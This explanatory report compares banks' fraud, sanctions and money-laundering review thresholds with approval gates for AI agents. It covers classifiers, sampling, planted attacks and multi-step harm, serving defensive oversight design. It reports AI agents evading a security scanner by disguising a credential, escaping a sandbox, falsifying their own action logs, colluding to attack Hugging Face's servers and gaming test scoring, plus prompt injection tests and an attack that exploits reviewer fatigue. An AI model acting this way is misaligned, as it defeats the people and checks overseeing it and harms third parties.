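Anthropic also worked with outside companies to test auto mode against deliberate attacks. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex with Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned the comparison and notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

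The attacks almost never worked on the Claude models without auto mode either, with an average success rate of 0.09%. The models' own resistance therefore explains nearly all of the low success rate with auto mode, and the test shows little about how many attacks the classifier would stop if a model were fooled.

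## Where the precedent fits AI agents and where it breaks

The two tables compare six kinds of financial review with the approval of actions by coding agents such as Claude Code.

| Case | When the check happens | How common harm is | Loss and recovery | Evidence about past harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Mostly after the payment | About 0.015% of euro-area card payments | Limited by what the thief can spend; chargebacks can reverse payments | Good, but late |
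| Instant payments in Brazil | Before the money leaves | No reliable figure | The whole transfer; victims got back 9% of the value in accepted claims | Victims' claims |
| Money-laundering alerts | Usually after the money has moved | Unknown; about 4% of alerts led to a report at large US banks | Falls on crime victims and society | Weak: a report records only a suspicion |
| Sanctions screening | Before the payment | About 4 true matches in 10 million items | A legal violation that the bank can't undo | Good for alerts, poor for misses |
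| EU payments exempt from confirmation | During the payment | Must stay below 0.005% to 0.13% of value | At most €500 per payment | Audited fraud rates |
| UK consent requests | Before the payment | Unknown; the National Crime Agency refused 5% of requests | Criminal money that investigators might have frozen | Weak: no count of criminal payments approved |
| Coding agents | Before the action | Unknown | From a lost minute to a deleted database | Weak: only the harm that somebody notices |

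| Case | Who pays for a miss | Who pays for a false alarm | Does anyone test below the cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Usually the bank or the shop | Genuine customers and shops | Firms differ, but cardholders report many misses anyway |
| Instant payments in Brazil | Mostly the victim | Customers whose transfers the bank delays or refuses | Unknown |
| Money-laundering alerts | Crime victims, and the bank if a regulator acts | Bank staff and public investigators | Regulators expect it; U.S. Bank stopped after half of its sample led to reports |
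| Sanctions screening | The bank, however careful it was | Customers and reviewers | Regulators advise it; Starling Bank missed a faulty setting for years |
| EU payments exempt from confirmation | The provider or the customer | Customers who have to confirm | In effect, since the fraud rate includes exempt payments |
| UK consent requests | Crime victims | Customers, who wait without learning why | No published sample of approved payments |
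| Coding agents | The user and sometimes outsiders | Usually the agent, which retries; sometimes the user | Researchers plant dangerous commands |

No financial case matches agent approval in every respect. The check comes before the action, as in sanctions screening, but the evidence about past harm is as poor as in anti-money-laundering review. An agent can also retry with little effort after an action is wrongly blocked, which has no close equivalent in banking.

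Even if the precedent fits AI agents well, banks' methods may not be worth copying. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (2025) cites research that found little evidence that heavy spending on compliance has made laundering harder or more expensive.

### Who has made the comparison

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "oversight layers" for agents. Each consists of a monitor that detects when an action needs outside attention and an interface through which a person or a trusted program can step in. In one example, an attacker tricks an agent into emptying its user's bank account. The paper suggests detecting such actions much as card issuers detect fraud, and mentions account freezes as another model. It also warns that people may ignore flags that come too often. But the comparison with banks takes up only a few sentences, and the paper doesn't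 discuss how banks set their alert thresholds.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that bank fraud is a poor model for approving agents' actions, which is more like moderating online content, where outcomes arrive late and people disagree about what is risky. With fraud, a bank eventually learns which cases were real, so it can measure both its software and its staff against those outcomes and use whichever predicts better. This describes card fraud fairly well, but not money laundering. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a paper on insurers, notes that laundering models typically learn to predict filed reports instead of confirmed crimes.

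*Policy Cards* (2025) borrows banks' rules directly. A policy card is a set of rules that software can enforce while an agent works. In the paper's retail-banking example, an agent may pay up to 2,000 to a known payee if the risk score is below 0.70. The agent needs approval if the score is higher, if it is paying 1,000 or more to a new payee, or if the payee's name partly matches a sanctions list. A confirmed sanctions match blocks the payment.

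These rules have the same flaw as a single score cutoff. If the score were a true probability, a payment of 1,900 with a 65% chance of harm could go through without review, while a payment of 10 with a 70% chance would need approval.

The published comparison is thin, and most proposals for agent approvals appear to have developed without it.

### Proposals for tiered approval

Many proposals sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether someone could undo it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three tiers. The agent carries out routine, reversible actions freely. For medium-risk actions, the user gets a notification and perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. The middle tier treats silence as consent, as the UK does with suspicious payments. But the UK gives the National Crime Agency seven working days to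 object, while a user who is away when the notification arrives could easily miss a 30-second window.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses the same two criteria. Its gate first blocks actions on a ban list, then approves actions on an automatic-approval list, and sends only the rest to people.

*POLAR* (2026) scores each plan by the reversibility of its least reversible step. The 979 plans that passed its cutoff of 0.80 had only four different scores, which depended mainly on whether the agent could reverse the least reversible step, limit its effects or only compensate for them. Raising the cutoff to 0.90 would have excluded 32% of these plans, and raising it to 0.95 would have excluded no more. Setting a cutoff on such a score amounts to choosing which categories of action to allow.

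Other proposals start from expected cost. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) adds up the cost of an agent's decisions, the extra cost of those it passes to people and a penalty for each error it makes alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes an effect that the card-fraud formula leaves out, which is that one unreviewed error can lead to others. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of a review, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action and β the strength of this spread. The expected cost per action is then

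(1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa).

If the harm h is greater than the review cost c, the operator should review everything. If h is smaller, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh), or everything if that exceeds 1. In the paper's low-stakes example, h is a third of c and the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is 78%, which implies that β is about 1.28.

With a $3 review and $1 of harm, the best mix of reviewed and unreviewed actions costs $2.22 per action, compared with $2.28 for no review and $3 for full review. The gain over no review is small because the formula treats all actions as equally risky. An operator who used a score to pick the riskiest fifth of actions for review should save much more.

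### Scarce reviewers and rare harm

The limit on reviewers' time carries over directly to AI agents. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats an agent's autonomy as a budget constrained by money, acceptable risk and human attention. Turan simulated what happens when attention runs out. An AI model scored 125 actions by coding agents, and a simulated reviewer judged those that scored above a cutoff. The reviewer made no errors at first but became less reliable after a set number of reviews.

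When the reviewer started to tire after 25 reviews, the best cutoff sent 64% of actions to review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was reviewed. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by placing one malicious action after 50 harmless ones. The malicious action had a 40% chance of approval if the gate flagged 88% of harmless actions, but the attack failed if the gate flagged only 26%, because the reviewer stayed alert.

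These results depend on how quickly reviewers are assumed to tire, and about two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. A bigger doubt is whether reviewers will stay scarce, because software can now do much of the reviewing. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code's classifier caught far more of the planted commands than people did. But Chan and colleagues point out that better monitors cost more to run. People will also still have to judge the cases that software can't decide, which will probably be harder than average.

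Banks' experience with rare harm applies to AI agents as long as few of the agents' actions are harmful. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, about 98% of the Claude Code classifier's blocks are false alarms. But the rate of harm can change much faster among agents than among bank customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over 90% of a group of 533 agents quickly joined in, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

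In the simulation of Brazilian payments, the queue-aware rule raised its cutoff when alerts piled up. Doing the same for AI agents could be a serious mistake, because a sudden rise in alerts may mean that many agents have started doing the same dangerous thing. The operator should pause the agents until someone has read a sample of the alerts.

### Incentives that inflate alerts

Banks file needless reports because regulators punish them only for failing to report. Developers of AI agents have a similar reason to make agents ask for too many approvals, because the developer gets the blame if an agent sends a disastrous email, while the user has to answer the unnecessary questions. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents a system in which a person supervises AI agents that browse the web and write code. The instructions for the model that decides which actions need approval include "When unsure, err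 on the side of caution and require human approval."

Commercial pressure can also lead to too few prompts, since users dislike interruptions and some turn off Claude Code's permission checks. Chan and colleagues add that AI companies may be reluctant to let users restrict activities the companies profit from, such as purchases. Some developers may therefore resemble U.S. Bank, which raised too few alerts, more than the banks that report whenever in doubt. Whether an agent asks too often or too rarely probably depends on who is held responsible for the damage. A company's security team will want more prompts than the programmers who have to respond to them.

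### Sampling what passes

An operator who inspects only blocked actions can't learn which harmful actions the gate allows, just as U.S. Bank couldn't learn what it was missing after it stopped testing below its alert limits. But reviewing random samples of allowed actions takes a lot of work when harm is rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 allowed actions are harmful, reviewers would have to read 30,000 of them and find no harmful ones.

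Operators can test a gate with fewer actions by planting known dangerous ones than by waiting for unsafe ones to occur in ordinary use. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, calculates that if a gate stops all 59 planted attempts, its operator can be 95% confident that it stops at least 95% of similar attempts. If 1% of ordinary actions were unsafe, the operator would need about 7,200 ordinary actions to have a 95% chance of seeing 59 unsafe ones. If 1 in 10,000 were unsafe, the operator would need around 720,000.

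Planted attempts don't show how often real ones happen, how many harmless actions the gate blocks, or how it handles dangers nobody thought to plant, so an operator should also read a small random sample of allowed actions, mainly to look for surprises.

### Permission that depends on measured errors

EU payment providers can lose their exemption from customer confirmation when their fraud rate gets too high. Srivastava proposes a similar rule for an AI agent that issues refunds. In an invented example, 1% of refunds are unsafe, each unsafe refund costs $200, and the company accepts expected losses of up to $300,000 a year. Its reviewers can check 600 refunds a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they check.

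In a pilot with 300 refunds a day, expected losses would be only $219,000 a year even with no review, so staying within the limit would not show that the review was good enough for a larger launch. At 1,644 refunds a day, losses without review would be $1.2 million a year. To stay within the limit, the company would have to stop 75% of the unsafe refunds, but its reviewers would stop only 31%. Under the proposal, it may expand only after live tests that apply to the larger scale show that its controls stop enough unsafe refunds. A check after the money has gone out doesn't count as prevention, though any money it recovers reduces the loss.

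The loss limit can be stricter than the cost formula. With automated checks that pass doubtful refunds to people, the company's expected loss would be $333,033, slightly over the limit. Cutting volume to 1,400 refunds a day would bring it under, but would reduce net gain by about $298,000 a year while avoiding only $49,000 of expected losses. A company that cared only about average cost would reject the cut, but the cut makes more sense if the company doubts its estimates or fears a loss far above the average. Both concerns are reasonable with a new agent.

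An agent's measured error rate is harder to trust than a payment provider's fraud rate, which relies on customers' complaints and an audit. The operator usually writes the agent's tests, and the developer may soon replace the model. Srivastava therefore ignores tests more than 180 days old and results from an agent that had less authority or closer supervision.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also limits an agent's permission to the kind of work it was tested on. In one example, an agent investigates alerts about split deposits and rapid transfers, and an analyst approves each result. Good performance on these alerts doesn't qualify the agent to handle sanctions evasion or terrorist financing.

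An operator can also set the standard before seeing the results, so that it can't pick a convenient one later. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* did this for software that decides which permissions an agent needs, requiring precision of at least 90% and a rate of wrongly withheld permissions below 10%. Its recommended confidence cutoffs for granting a permission also vary with risk, from 40% for the safest permissions to 80% for the most dangerous.

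### Losses with no ceiling

An agent with access to a company's live database could do far more damage than a card thief, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for irreversible actions. Fraud is closer to this case when it involves instant payments like Brazil's, which victims rarely recover. Anthropic also estimates that most agent actions are reversible.

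The cost formula still works for a large but limited loss, and gives a lower cutoff. If a false block costs $10, the cutoff is about 1% for an action that could do $1,000 of damage and 0.001% for one that could do $1 million. Checking that a score is accurate at the 0.001% level would take about 300,000 similar actions, none of them harmful, which few operators will have.

An operator should therefore prevent the worst outcomes by removing the access that makes them possible, not by setting a cutoff. This is safer than a ban, which a classifier may fail to apply. For less extreme losses, a limit on amounts can help, as it does with exempt payments in the EU. In Srivastava's example, if a $100 limit on refunds halved the cost of each unsafe refund, it would cut the expected loss under automated checks from $333,033 to $166,517.

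### Harm that nobody reports

Cardholders notice strange payments on their statements and complain, but an agent's user may never look through everything it changed, and a leaked file could go unnoticed for months. People also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-focused reviewer. It labeled 45 of the actions safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic one. Human reviewers may agree with each other more or less than these simulated ones did.

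Agents can also interfere with the evidence. METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. The cases it found were small tests, but it could have missed more sophisticated ones. An operator should therefore keep its main logs where agents can't reach them.

When some harmful actions go unreported, the model's scores are too low, as they are in card fraud when reports arrive late, so the cutoff should be lower too. If people notice only half of the harmful actions, an operator who wants to block actions with a 2% chance of harm should set the cutoff at 1%. This correction works only if the unreported cases resemble the reported ones. If nobody reports a certain kind of harm, the model may score it close to zero, and only sampling or planted tests will reveal it.

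### One model behind many agents

When a fraud investigator misjudges a new trick, a colleague may catch it the next day. Thousands of AI agents may run on the same model, with the same classifier checking their actions, so they may all repeat one mistake. If 100 agents issued the same harmful command, a single classifier might stop all of them or none. Separate human reviewers who each had an 80% chance of catching it would stop about 80, and the operator would soon learn of the problem.

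Banks have this problem too, because they often buy software from the same vendors. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) models how the failure of one AI vendor could spread through the banking system. It notes that if the vendor's software gradually got worse at ranking alerts, the banks would not see a loss immediately, and laundering would go undetected for longer. On the other hand, one correction to a shared model can protect every customer at once.

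A lower cutoff helps little when the shared classifier gives a harmful command a very low score. Operators need to review the model version instead of the single action. When someone confirms a serious failure in one agent, the operator should search for the same behaviour in every agent that uses that version, and pause them all if necessary. A second classifier would also help if it made different mistakes, which is more likely if it uses a different model.

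### Explanations, retries, confinement and retraining

A firm that runs AI agents can confine them to a test environment, and a developer can retrain the model. A bank can do neither with a customer, though it can ask the customer to explain a payment. Confinement and retraining make some agent actions easier to control than payments, but both have limits.

An agent's explanation of its actions can reveal a problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that disguised a login credential after a security scanner blocked its first attempt, and told the user it was avoiding the scanner. But a convincing explanation can also lead a reviewer to approve something dangerous, which is why Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before its classifier decides. A reviewer can safely block an action because of what the agent admits, but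 should be slower to allow one because the agent gives a good excuse.

Easy retries justify a lower cutoff only if the second attempt is safer than the first. *agent-risk* (2026) used records of 7,200 runs to study two gates that let an agent continue after a refusal. When each refusal was assumed to end the run, one gate appeared to meet the study's standard for harm and task success, but it failed once the agent's later actions were included. Operators should therefore lower the cutoff where retries are harmless, but stop an agent that keeps looking for ways around a refusal.

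Confinement removes the need for a cutoff on anything the agent can't reach, as long as the agent can't escape. OpenAI told the same internal model to post some results only to the company's Slack. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on a public website, as the instructions for the benchmark it was working on required.

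Developers need to know why the model misbehaved before they retrain it. METR wants independent investigators to ask whether misbehaviour came from particular training runs and whether the planned fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Harm spread over many steps

Splitting cash into smaller deposits to avoid the $10,000 report is a crime called structuring. According to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, it covers cash transactions of any size, at one or more banks, on one or more days, by one person or several acting together, if the purpose is to avoid the report. If a bank knows that several cash deposits in one day come from the same person, it must also add them up across all its branches and treat the total as one transaction, according to the FFIEC manual.

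These rules change the unit of review instead of the cutoff. Lowering the limit to $5,000 would have led people to make smaller deposits. But totals don't prove intent, and the FFIEC warns banks not to assume that deposits of $9,900 on a Monday and a Wednesday are structuring. Banks have to look at the customer's history.

An agent's steps can also add up to harm that can't be seen in any single step. If each of 200 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, the whole task has an 18% chance of causing harm, even though each step is far below a 2% cutoff. The danger is greater when the agent combines steps on purpose, as the model that disguised its credential did.

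After incidents of that kind, OpenAI suspended internal use of the model and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and it judged the misses minor. It published no catch rate or false-alarm rate, and the replay covered only known failures, so this is weak evidence that the monitor would catch new ones.

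The Hugging Face incident involved many agents as well as many steps. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scoring. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

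One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the group useful information. According to METR, the agents realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

A gate that checked one action at a time could have missed much of the preparation, since sharing a file or asking another agent for help can look harmless. But the comparison with structuring is limited because breaking into another company's servers is dangerous in itself, and a good gate should stop it even without information about earlier actions. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so its report doesn't show how much a better gate would have prevented.

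Because of this kind of harm, the unit of review should be the whole task for a single agent and the whole group for agents that can affect each other. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests that the software coordinating a group of agents should request human review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs across the group.

Banks can add up deposits because they know whose account each one enters. Agents are harder to track. Chan and colleagues point out that common login tokens can't link an agent's activity across services or connect helper agents to the one that created them. They propose giving each agent an identifier that stays with it, which would help an operator add up the actions of related agents. But in the Hugging Face incident the agents were supposed to be unrelated, so the operator would also have needed to watch for contact between them.

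Reviewing whole tasks is expensive. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days to study some 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages, and it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Most operators will have to start with cheaper signals, such as the number of refused actions or the total spent, and save full reviews for tasks where these look wrong. Each total needs its own cutoff, and agents may learn to stay below it, as depositors do. Contact between agents that are supposed to work alone needs no cutoff, because a single message is enough reason to stop them and investigate.
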